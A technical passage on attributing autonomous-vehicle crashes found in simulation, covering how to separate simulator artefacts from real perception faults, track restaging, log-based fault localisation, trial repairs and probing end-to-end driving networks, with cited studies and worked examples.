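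A crash caused by an unrealistic rendered image is a spurious counterexample, a failure found in simulation that would not occur with real sensors. Ground-truth replay cannot distinguish it from a perception fault, because giving the planner ground truth bypasses both the image and the detector. The car stops in the rerun whichever was at fault. Runs with an always-right and an always-wrong classifier have the same limitation, since neither classifier uses the image.

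Simulator artefacts mostly affect verdicts against perception. If the hazard persists with a ground-truth object list, the scene's rendering did not affect the list the planner received. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

A falsifier makes spurious counterexamples more common, much as it favours failures with several errors, because it looks for any scene in which the detector fails, whatever the cause. Suppose a real weakness makes the detector fail in 0.5% of scenes and unrealistic rendering makes it fail in another 2%. Then 80% of the failures are spurious even if the falsifier picks scenes at random. If it instead searches near the first failure it finds, it may return dozens of failures caused by the same unrealistic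 texture.

In other kinds of falsification, it is simple to check whether a failure is an artefact. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searches for failures on a neural network that approximates the system, then reruns each one on the actual system model. If a failure doesn't recur, the method excludes it and keeps searching. For a driving stack, the equivalent is rerunning the failure with a real car on a real road, so engineers usually start with less expensive tests.

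| Test | If the detector still misses the object | If it now detects the object |
|---|---|---|
| Vary rendering details | The miss doesn't depend on those details | The miss depends on at least one of them |
| Use a second renderer or sensor model | A quirk of the first renderer is less likely | At least one renderer is wrong about this scene |
| Run the detector on matching real frames | The weakness is real | The miss was an artefact, or the frames differ in some way that matters |
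| Restage the scene on a track | The weakness can affect a real car | The miss was an artefact, or the restaging was inexact |

### Varying the rendering

The engineer can render the frame at 0.8 s in 100 versions with every object in the same place, and count how often the detector misses the vehicle. This requires only an open-loop test. A closed-loop rerun then shows whether the remaining misses still cause a crash.

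How to interpret the result depends on which details were changed. Some have no counterpart in reality, such as shadow resolution or the distance at which the simulator switches vehicle models. If the miss disappears when the simulator always uses the detailed model, an artefact is the best explanation. Other details, such as paint colour, road texture and the angle of the sun, also vary in reality. A detector that misses only white vehicles against a bright sky may have a real weakness, even if the miss remains in just three of the 100 versions.

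The count also needs a baseline. If the detector misses similar vehicles in 3% of ordinary simulated frames, three misses in 100 versions are normal, but the cause of 95 misses is something the versions share. That could be the vehicle's unusual shape, which the detector would also encounter on real roads, or a badly made 3D model of it.

Published counts of how often a detector's misses persist after such changes are hard to find, so there is no established threshold for calling a miss an artefact.

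### A second renderer

A second renderer can expose a problem that all 100 versions share. For lidar, the engineer can use a second sensor model, such as one that uses a different method to calculate how many points return from a dark surface.

Agreement between two renderers is stronger evidence of a real perception weakness when the renderers are more independent. Suppose a miss is initially judged equally likely to come from a real weakness or an artefact, and the second renderer would reproduce 80% of real weaknesses. If it would reproduce only 5% of artefacts, a repeated miss raises the probability of a real weakness to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. If both renderers use the same 3D vehicle models and the second would reproduce 30% of artefacts, the probability rises only to 73%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows what share of artefacts the renderers have in common.

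*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulated and real tests. It concludes that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that results will match physical tests when the simulators agree. It recommends that tool developers document what their simulators have in common.

### Matching real frames

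The most direct way to check a detector is to run it on real images. In the running example, the engineer would look for recordings of a similar stopped vehicle at about 48 m, in similar light and from the same camera. If the detector misses the vehicle in those recordings too, the weakness is real, although it may not be the only reason for the simulated miss.

A gap between real and simulated results doesn't by itself prove a simulator artefact. *DriveE2E* found that a detector performed worse on its simulated images than on a real dataset, and attributed most of the drop to the sensor data. But it notes that similar gaps appear between real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors. An engineer who compares simulated images from one camera with real images from another may therefore mistake the effect of the different camera for a simulator artefact.

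Matching results on real and simulated images can still mislead, because the detector may reach them in different ways. It might miss a real truck because of glare and a simulated one because of a flat texture. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) propose a check for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. For each image, they search for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount, and map where the change falls. They then compare the maps for a real image and its synthetic counterpart.

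They applied the method to one steering network and two networks that mark lanes and drivable road, using synthetic images from ten image generators. Similar outputs were at best a weak and inconsistent sign that a network had relied on similar parts of the image. They did not test object detectors. The search for a small change is also noisy, so the maps are better for finding suspicious cases than for settling them.

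### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

Real frames show only the views that the car's cameras recorded. Neural reconstruction builds a 3D scene from a recorded drive and renders new views of it. Two common methods are neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store the scene in a neural network, and Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many soft, coloured blobs. Because the textures and lighting come from the recording, a detector's failures should depend less on artificial materials.

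Reconstruction introduces its own artefacts. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, ran three camera-based detectors on real frames and on reconstructions of the same frames. To measure how well the detections agreed, they treated those on one set of images as correct and scored those on the other set against them, then swapped the sets and averaged the two results. The scores below are out of 100.

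| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, reconstructed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

Most of the loss came from missed objects and false detections, the errors a falsifier would find, rather than from errors in position or size. The conditions were also favourable, because the rendered views lay between recorded ones and the test left out night scenes and heavy rain, where the method could not reproduce lens flare or spray. The method also treated pedestrians as rigid objects.

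Lindström and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the detectors further on rendered or similar images. This raised PETR's agreement from 55.4 to 70.7 in one version. But retraining produces a different detector, so if it no longer misses the stopped vehicle, the engineer still doesn't know whether the original would have missed it in reality.

Agreement fell further as the viewpoint moved away from the recorded path. For a retrained BEVFormer, it was 77.4 on the path, 68.3 at 1 m to the side and 59.5 at 2 m. Part of this drop may not be a simulator artefact, since even a perfect image from a new position can hide an object or show it from an unfamiliar angle.

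Rendering has improved since, but the newer results are weak evidence about individual misses. *Instant NuRec* (2026) rebuilds a scene in about 1.5 s instead of 75 minutes, and five versions of a driving policy ranked the same with both methods. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which generates the camera images with a learned video model, also preserved the ranking of policies obtained with reconstructed scenes. But a ranking can stay the same even if the crashes happen in different scenes. One policy might crash in 10 scenes and another in 20 under both renderers, even if neither policy crashes in the same scene under both. Neither comparison used new drives with a real car.

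*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares simulated driving with real driving. It rebuilds a recorded urban drive as a CARLA scenario and renders it with Gaussian splatting. With this rendering, a camera-based driving network behaved more like it had in the real runs than with CARLA's usual graphics. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one urban scenario and a network without a separate detector.

Before editing a reconstruction, an engineer can test whether it is trustworthy by rendering the recorded drive unchanged and checking that the detector gives the same output as on the real frames. This check serves the same purpose as a pass-through run. If the detector misses the vehicle in the unchanged reconstruction but not in the recording, a later miss in an edited version is weak evidence of a perception fault.

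The check doesn't cover views the recorded car never had. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* counts a collision only if the car is within 4 m of its recorded path, where the reconstruction is most reliable. Earlier braking in the same lane usually stays within such a limit, but a swerve may not. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) tests new viewpoints by building the scene from the front camera alone, rendering the front-left camera's view, and comparing detections on the render with those on that camera's real images.

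Objects that the falsifier adds are harder to check, because no recording contains them. *RealityBridge* (2026), which presents a method for repairing edited Gaussian-splatting scenes, reports that these scenes contain diverse failures and that rare small objects degrade easily. The method also needs special training data to restore people. A pedestrian that the falsifier inserts into a real street may be the least realistic thing in the image, and the crash depends on whether the detector finds them.

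### Restaging a failure on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a real track. They ran Apollo on a digital copy of a California test site in the LGSVL simulator, and then in a real Lincoln MKZ at the site. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

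The falsifier varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests and restaged them with a dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
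| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 based on safe simulations (93.3%) were safe. Both simulated failures recurred at least once. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.009 with Fisher's exact test, if we treat all 23 runs as independent), but eight runs are too few to estimate the unsafe rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%.

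The researchers then looked for the causes by playing back the track recordings in Apollo's visualization tool. They call these causes hypothesized.

| Track run | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, run 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision) | Perception |
| First failure, run 2 | 2.23 m | 2.24 m | Planning |
| Second failure, run 1 | 1.91 m | 2.44 m | Prediction |
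| Second failure, run 3 | 1.91 m | 1.58 m | Planning |
| Second failure, run 4 | 1.91 m | 2.24 m | Planning |
| Marginally safe test, run 1 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m | Planning |

In the perception failure, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and hit the dummy. In the planning failures, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them. In the prediction failure, it expected the pedestrian to walk around the car.

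Restaging the same test produced different suspected causes, so a crash can recur on the track for a different reason than in simulation. Suppose Apollo hit a simulated pedestrian because it failed to detect the pedestrian's unrealistic shape, but on the track it detected the dummy and hit it because its planner kept switching between decisions. The simulated failure would count as confirmed, although the detector had worked on the track. Fremont and colleagues list causes only for the track runs, so their results cannot show how often the cause was the same in simulation. To confirm a perception fault, the engineer has to find the same missed detection in the track recording, not just the same crash.

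The researchers also did not swap any module. The missed pedestrian is a plausible cause of the collision, but a planner that did not inch forward might have avoided it. A simulation could test this by using the motion measured on the track, first with a similar miss and then with a ground-truth object list. The researchers resimulated four track runs five times each with the measured timing, but they did so to compare the car's movements. The largest deviations between track and simulation were 5 to 11 metres or seconds, depending on the run, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations.

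These deviations had several possible sources besides perception. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight slope badly. The simulated lidar may have returned fewer points, the software ran on different computers, and a person started the dummy when a timer ran out. Any of these may be why a simulated failure doesn't recur on the track. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar in these tests, so the tests reveal little about the effects of artificial textures or lighting.

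Restaging is also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs, so an engineer would normally reserve it for misses that remain after the other tests.

### Dismissing a real weakness

The opposite mistake is to call a real detector weakness an artefact, which is easy to do when the simulated scene looks odd. Almost any simulated image differs visibly from a real one, and that difference may not have caused the detector to fail.

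A few clean real frames are weak evidence, as are a few clean reruns. If the detector misses a certain kind of vehicle in 5% of real frames, an engineer who tries 20 independent frames has a 36% chance of seeing no misses. Consecutive frames from one recording are even weaker evidence because they are not independent.

In the model-car experiments with motion capture, Lambertenghi and colleagues found both false alarms and hidden faults. They tested a camera-based driving network and a modular system with lidar, each in simulation and on the real car. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives with its own sensors and a computer adds simulated objects to the sensor data. The table shows failed runs.

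| Software and course | Simulation | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles in and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles in and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Same, with ground-truth obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | Not tested | 0 of 8 |

The first row looks like a rendering artefact, because the network had learned from real images and failed on simulated ones, but mixed reality restored its normal behaviour. In the second room, however, the network passed every simulated run and failed every real one, so its simulated results were not consistently too pessimistic.

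The last two rows amount to ground-truth replay on a physical car. Supplying correct obstacle positions reduced the failures from four in eight to none (*p* ≈ 0.04), which supports the researchers' conclusion that perception caused them. The same swap in simulation could not have shown this, because the simulated sensors were too clean to produce a failure.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three comparisons, so it may be a useful step before full restaging. But the car was small, the courses were simple and each setup had at most eight runs. The simulated obstacles can also look artificial, even when everything around them is real.

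Dismissing a real weakness as an artefact is usually worse than the opposite mistake, because the weakness stays in the car. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs, and suggest that stricter acceptance criteria may be appropriate where missed failures are more serious. A single miss should therefore stay open as a possible perception fault until the engineer has positive evidence that it is an artefact, such as a rendering setting that reliably turns the miss on and off, together with enough matching real frames in which the detector sees the object.

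## Attribution from logs, trial repairs and end-to-end networks

Ground-truth replay requires that the engineer can repeat the crash and replace a module. Sometimes the engineer has only a recording of the crash, or the driving software is a single neural network with no object list. The engineer then needs other evidence, which can also be used to check an attribution made by replay.

### Reading causes from a crash recording

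*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyzes recordings of Apollo crashes without rerunning them. It divides each recording into 0.08 s frames and discards stretches with no junction, crossing or other road user nearby. This removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of those that mattered for the analysis.

For the remaining frames, the tool plots the car's planned distance against time. It also marks the stretches of road that other road users occupy at each moment, both as the car predicted them and as they were later recorded. A plan is safe if its curve stays clear of the occupied stretches. The tool checks each suspicious frame in the order shown below.

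| What the tool finds | Causal event | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| The car gave the other road user the priority "ignore" | Wrong priority prediction | 26 |
| The plan avoids the predicted positions but not the actual ones | Wrong trajectory prediction | 51 |
| The plan leads to a collision after a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction | Wrong behavioural planning | 17 |
| The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed leads to a collision | Wrong motion planning | 67 |
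| The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it | Vehicle out of control | 103 |

The tool found at least one event in 103 of 110 crashes (93.6%). But it found 264 events in those 103 crashes, an average of about 2.6 per crash, and it does not test which of them were necessary for the crash. All the crashes happened in rain or snow, and "vehicle out of control" appears in all 103, so it does not distinguish one crash from another.

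Sun and colleagues also injected eight faults into Apollo and recorded 1,206 crashes. They took the event that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause, which was right for 96.4% of the prediction faults and 85.7% of the planning faults. In 105 of the 142 crashes the tool got wrong, it still found related events that occurred at the same time.

Duration is a poor guide to the cause of the crash at 6 m/s, because the track is missing for only a tenth of a second, while the planned path passes through the stopped vehicle for several seconds. None of the five events concerns perception either, so the tool would probably report wrong motion planning and leave out the broken track.

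### Testing hypotheses with language models

A module that behaves abnormally in a recording may only be reacting to another module's mistake. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example from Apollo in which the car stays behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it has room to overtake. The planner is too cautious, but only because the prediction module predicts that the other vehicle will get in the way. The bug is a filter in that module that removes valid paths.

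The paper's tool, HINT, uses language-model agents to look for explanations of this kind:

1. A program aligns the recorded messages in time, finds the interval in which the car violated the requirement, and draws the scene from above.
2. A language model turns the drawing and the measurements into a written description.
3. An agent lists possible module errors and picks the most promising one.
4. A prepared script checks whether that module's output fits its inputs, the map and what the later modules did.
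5. The agent rejects the hypothesis or makes it more specific, and continues until it can name a module and a type of error.

HINT then searches the module's code for behaviour that differs from its documentation. It needs no new simulation, so it is useful when reruns are slow or the original scenario is no longer available.

The researchers tested it on 63 injected faults and nine real Apollo bugs. It named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs (88.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 100%). Always answering "planning" would have been right for five of them. The written description seems to matter a lot, because without it accuracy on the real bugs fell to 33.3% and half of the analyses ran out of time.

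The larger problem for choosing between perception and planning is that the benchmark contains no perception faults, only faults in prediction, planning or control. The researchers explain that adding perception would require reproducible, reliably labelled failures. They also assume one dominant faulty module, and in their cases the failure follows the faulty behaviour by at most 5 s. The track in the running example breaks about 4 s before impact, so the delay would be within the tested range, but the benchmark doesn't cover the example's type of fault or its joint cause.

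Neither open-loop replay nor an agent's explanation can show whether the car would have stopped if the track had been unbroken. It makes sense to use the logs to choose which module to replace first, and then replace it.

### Finding the fault inside perception

If replay points to perception, the engineer can combine recorded messages with swaps inside the perception system. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for Autoware, where several branches process lidar and camera data before later modules merge their results.

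Their tool compares every module's output with the ground truth and records missing objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong positions or sizes. A module with a wrong output may not be faulty, since its input may have been wrong. The tool therefore replaces suspect outputs with correct ones and reruns the perception system. Where branches merge, it corrects the shortest branch first. If that makes the merged result correct, the tool searches only that branch. Within a branch, it corrects half of the modules at a time to find the faulty ones.

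The table compares its results with those of Wan and colleagues' method, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran on the same failures. The F1 score combines the share of named modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules that the method named.

| Faults in Autoware | F1, new method | F1, Wan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported by developers | 95.4% | 67.2% |
| One injected fault | 96.7% | 91.2% |
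| Several injected faults | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Wan and colleagues' method does almost as well as the new method when there is one fault, but when there are several, it stops too early and finds only 43% of the faulty modules. This is direct evidence that assuming a single fault reduces accuracy. The new method needed about three reruns and 4.7 minutes for each real fault.

The 95.4% comes from lenient scoring. An object may go missing because several branches each miss it, but the score compares the method's answer only with the branch it matches best. When the method had to identify the faulty modules in every branch, its F1 score on real faults fell to 78.3% with camera and lidar, and to 66.7% with two lidar branches.

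Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe failures that seem to require faults in two branches of perception at once, although they write that they found no failures in which several faults had to act together. In one Autoware failure, a neural network misses a cyclist beside a car and a separate clustering program merges the cyclist with the car. They met a similar failure on a real test vehicle, where a pedestrian stood close to a parked car. Correcting the clustering program alone made the pedestrian appear, and the pedestrian would presumably also have appeared if only the network's miss had been corrected.

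They also found an overdetermined failure in Apollo. The camera detector missed a pedestrian, but correcting the detector alone didn't help, because the fusion module discarded the correct detection. The pedestrian appeared only when they corrected both.

Another case from Wang, Zhou and colleagues shows how replacing the object list can miss a faulty input. An Autoware vehicle stopped in front of an uphill ramp because the planner read unfiltered lidar points as well as the object list, and the ramp looked like an obstacle in those points. The object recognition modules were not the cause. A ground-truth object list would have left the points in place, so the car would still have stopped, and the engineer would have attributed the failure to planning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also attribute it to planning, although filtering the points before they reach the planner might fix it equally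 well.

The method has no category for a changed identity number. In the running example, it could detect that the vehicle is missing at 0.8 s, but the object list at 0.9 s would look correct. It also measures success by perception's output, not by whether the car crashes, so it can't show that the error it finds affected the drive.

### Changing the scene and the settings

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for a cause that developers can adjust, namely a setting in the driving software. They first repeat the accident in a simulator and then work in three steps:

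1. Change the other road users or the surroundings as little as possible until the accident disappears. The changed object is the trigger.
2. Compare the messages in the two runs and find the module whose output suddenly starts to differ first.
3. Return to the original scene and change that module's settings as little as possible until the accident disappears.

The changes must leave the drive before the accident almost the same. Otherwise the search could always prevent a crash by keeping the car parked.

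In one type of crash, Apollo hits a car that is moving at 0.98 m/s. Apollo's prediction module treats anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. The crash does not happen if the other car moves at 1.2 m/s or if the threshold is lowered to 0.50 m/s.

To compare two messages, the tool scores each value 0 if it is the same in both and 1 if it isn't, then averages the scores level by level up the message's structure. A difference of 1 cm therefore counts as much as one of 10 m. To handle this, the tool treats the differences in the first few seconds as normal noise and looks for a sudden rise above them.

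Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 collisions and emergency stops of 12 types, and found a responsible setting for ten of them. The other two types, which covered seven cases, came from missing features, such as a way to avoid a car approaching from the side. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and choosing a module first reduced the number to search by 86% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

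However, the accident-free run may contain the same perception error as the accident. In the running example, moving the stopped vehicle from 60 m to 67 m away prevents the crash, because the car then stops 1 m short. The track breaks at 0.8 s in both runs, so comparing them does not reveal the break. If the search then turns to planning, raising the braking limit will prevent the crash, and a joint failure will look like a bad planner setting.

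### Trial repairs

Changing a setting is a simple form of trial repair, in which the engineer modifies the blamed module and reruns the failure. A successful repair is stronger evidence than a successful rerun with a perfect substitute, because the substitute may supply more than any real module could. A repaired tracker uses only the real detections, so if it prevents the crash, a better tracker was possible and would have been enough.

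The engineer should also test the repair on similar scenarios. The table applies three repairs to the crash at 6 m/s:

- **Tracker:** it keeps an object through one missed frame.
- **Evidence:** the planner adds up the time an object has been visible in one place, whatever its identity number, and keeps braking through short gaps.
- **Braking:** the planner brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 3 m/s².

| Scenario | No repair | Tracker | Evidence | Braking |
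|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original crash | Hits at 6.0 m/s | Stops 7.5 m short | Stops 6.0 m short | Stops 3.4 m short |
| Three frames missed from 0.8 s | Hits at 7.3 m/s | Hits at 7.3 m/s | Stops 3.0 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |
| Another frame missed at 1.6 s | Hits at 10.4 m/s | Stops 7.5 m short | Stops 6.0 m short | Hits at 8.3 m/s |
| Initial speed of 17 m/s | Hits at 11.1 m/s | Hits at 5.6 m/s | Hits at 6.4 m/s | Hits at 8.2 m/s |

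All three repairs prevent the original crash, as expected in a joint failure, so the repairs have to be compared on variants of the scenario. The tracker repair fails after a longer gap and the braking repair fails after a second gap, while the evidence repair handles both. At 17 m/s no single repair is enough, and the car needs both a better track and harder braking.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) generates such variants automatically. The tool extracts a pattern for the root cause from a failed run, uses a language model to generate changes to the road users, routes and weather, and applies fixed rules to turn those changes into scenarios. A variant might change the weather but keep the conflict between another road user and the car's route. This saves work, but the variants depend on the diagnosis. If the tool wrongly attributes the crash to the braking limit, it may produce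 many scenarios with weak braking and none with a second gap in the track. Some variants should therefore come from a search that doesn't use the diagnosis.

The third set of reruns is a regression set, which contains scenarios the car already completes safely. A tracker that keeps lost objects for longer may also keep false ones, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. *ADReFT* (2025), which corrects driving decisions while the car is moving, reports the share of previously successful scenarios in which the repair introduces a new violation. Feng and colleagues tested their changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every changed setting gave a higher success rate than the original. The success rate can rise even if some scenarios newly fail, so the engineer should compare the scenarios one by one. Even with no new failures in 200 independent runs, the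 true rate of new failures could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

### Repairs that hide another fault

A successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired module made the original mistake. The braking repair prevents the crash at 6 m/s by compensating for the perception error, but the recording of the repaired run still contains the broken track. Compensating may be the right decision if the perception contract requires the planner to tolerate such breaks, but the perception team should still hear about the error.

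LAV, a research driving system, brakes when a neural network gives a probability above 0.1 that braking is necessary. In two failures, raising this threshold prevents an unnecessary stop without correcting the network's mistake. In the first, the network reacts to a red truck as if it were a red light, and the car stops in a roundabout. Raising the threshold to 0.2 prevents the stop. In the second, the network responds to the wrong traffic light, and Feng and colleagues' search prevents the stop by raising the threshold to 0.9. At that threshold, the car would presumably also fail to brake for a real red light if the network gave a probability of 0.8. A regression set would expose this only if it included faint or partly hidden red lights.

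Repairs to driving strategy are especially likely to hide perception faults. *FixDrive* (2025) finds the moment at which an Apollo drive violates or nearly violates a requirement, and sends a description and a picture of the scene to a language model, which proposes a general change to the driving strategy. The tool then checks the change by rerunning the scenario. This can make the car safer with little effort. But slower driving or a larger following distance prevents many crashes whatever their cause, so a successful repair is weak evidence that planning was at fault.

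A repair can also work by accident. If it delays the car by one second, a pedestrian may have left the road by the time the car arrives. Shifting the pedestrian's start by a second or two in the variants tests for this. *ADReFT* uses another helpful control, comparing its repairs with random ones drawn from the same set of possible actions. If random changes to the planner prevent a crash about as often as the proposed repair, the crash was easily disrupted and the repair's success is weak evidence about its cause.

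To check whether a repair hides a fault, the engineer can look for the original error in the new recording, then undo the repair and rerun the scenario with ground truth in place of that error. If the car is safe in that run too, the crash was a joint failure.

### Networks without an object list

An end-to-end network takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory or driving commands. Its developers train it as a whole, and it may never produce an object list. HINT does not cover such networks, and Feng and colleagues note that their method can find the object that triggered the accident but not the module or setting responsible.

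Crash tests for these networks exist. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) places them in photorealistic scenes built from real sensor data and tests them with stationary, frontal and side collision scenarios modelled on the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP. It found serious weaknesses in leading end-to-end planners. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which presents a driving network based on video generation, uses the same test and compares its network with two others, UniAD and VAD. The test's score is

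$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - v_i / v_r\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the impact speed and *v<sub>r</sub>* is the speed at which the car would have hit the obstacle without reacting. The crash at 6 m/s would score 4 × (1 − 6/15) = 2.4. A car that never brakes scores 0, but the score is the same whether the network failed to recognize the obstacle or recognized it and drove on. The images come from a neural reconstruction, so an unrealistic image could also be the reason.

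Removing the obstacle from the scene, or changing its colour or shape, is a good first test. If the network brakes for a white van but not for a grey one in the same place, its response depends on appearance, which suggests a perception problem. If it brakes for neither, the problem could be in perception or planning.

The engineer can also run a reference planner that receives the true positions of all visible objects. *ADReFT*, for example, uses Roach, which drives with perfect perception data. Such a run can show that the crash was avoidable, but not what the end-to-end network recognized, because the reference planner replaces the whole network.

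### Replacing part of a network

Some end-to-end networks, such as UniAD, have recognizable stages. UniAD's developers trained its tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning stages together, but an engineer can still read the predicted boxes and paths from the earlier stages to help diagnose a failure. If the tracking output never includes a stopped vehicle, the engineer would first suspect a recognition error.

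Substituting a correct box is harder, because the stages mainly exchange lists of learned numbers that have no fixed meaning. The engineer would have to train an encoder to convert a true box into such a list. The planning stage also receives features computed from the images, and these might contain little trace of the vehicle that the encoded box describes. If the car brakes after the substitution, the later stages can respond to the vehicle when it is clearly represented in their input. If the car still crashes, the planning stage may have relied on the image features, or the encoder may have been poor. Sending the network's own predicted boxes through the encoder is equivalent to a pass-through run and should reproduce the original crash.

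UniAD's predicted occupancy map, which marks the ground that other road users will cover, is easier to replace. The last step of planning uses it to move the trajectory away from occupied areas, and the simulator can supply a correct version. But replacing the map tests only that step.

Another method, which needs no encoder, starts with a nearly identical run in which the network does brake, for example with the van painted white. The engineer copies some of the network's internal values from that run into the failed one. Copying only the values for the patch of road where the van stands is more informative than copying every value at one stage, which would just make the later stages repeat the successful run. If the car brakes after the smaller swap, the later stages work and the grey van's representation was too weak. None of the studies described here tried such a swap in a closed-loop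 crash test.

### When the network contains information it doesn't use

If a network has no readable stages, the engineer can train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether a vehicle is blocking the lane. For a list of internal values *h*, a linear probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and reports a vehicle if *s* is above zero. The engineer learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from scenes in which the answer is known, then applies the probe to the moment when the car failed to brake.

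Even if the probe detects the stopped vehicle, the planning part of the network may not have used the information the probe found, so the result doesn't show that the network recognized the vehicle and made a bad plan. Suppose two internal values, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, both rise from 0 to 1 when a vehicle blocks the lane. They nearly always rise together in training, but the network's braking depends only on *h*<sub>1</sub>, while the probe relies on *h*<sub>2</sub>. In the failed run, *h*<sub>2</sub> rises and *h*<sub>1</sub> doesn't, so the probe detects a vehicle even though the signal that controls the brakes is absent.

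A large enough probe could also learn to recognize the vehicle from the camera image's pixels alone, even if the driving network learned nothing about vehicles. A simple probe reduces this risk, but it might still respond to something that usually accompanies a stopped vehicle, such as a queue in the next lane. Rendering the same scene without the vehicle tests for this, because the probe should then detect nothing.

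To find out whether the network uses the information, the engineer has to change it and watch the car. The smallest change that moves the probe's score from *s* to a chosen value *s*\* is

$$h' = h + \frac{s^* - s}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In a scene where the car normally brakes, the engineer lowers the score until the probe no longer reports the vehicle. In the example with two values, this changes only *h*<sub>2</sub>, so the car still brakes and the engineer learns that the probe was reading an unused signal. If the car stops braking, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, the network probably uses the signal. The failed run is then better evidence of a planning error, because the car did not brake even though a signal that normally makes it brake was present.

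A probe's failure to detect a vehicle is also inconclusive. The network may represent the vehicle's presence in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples of that kind of vehicle.
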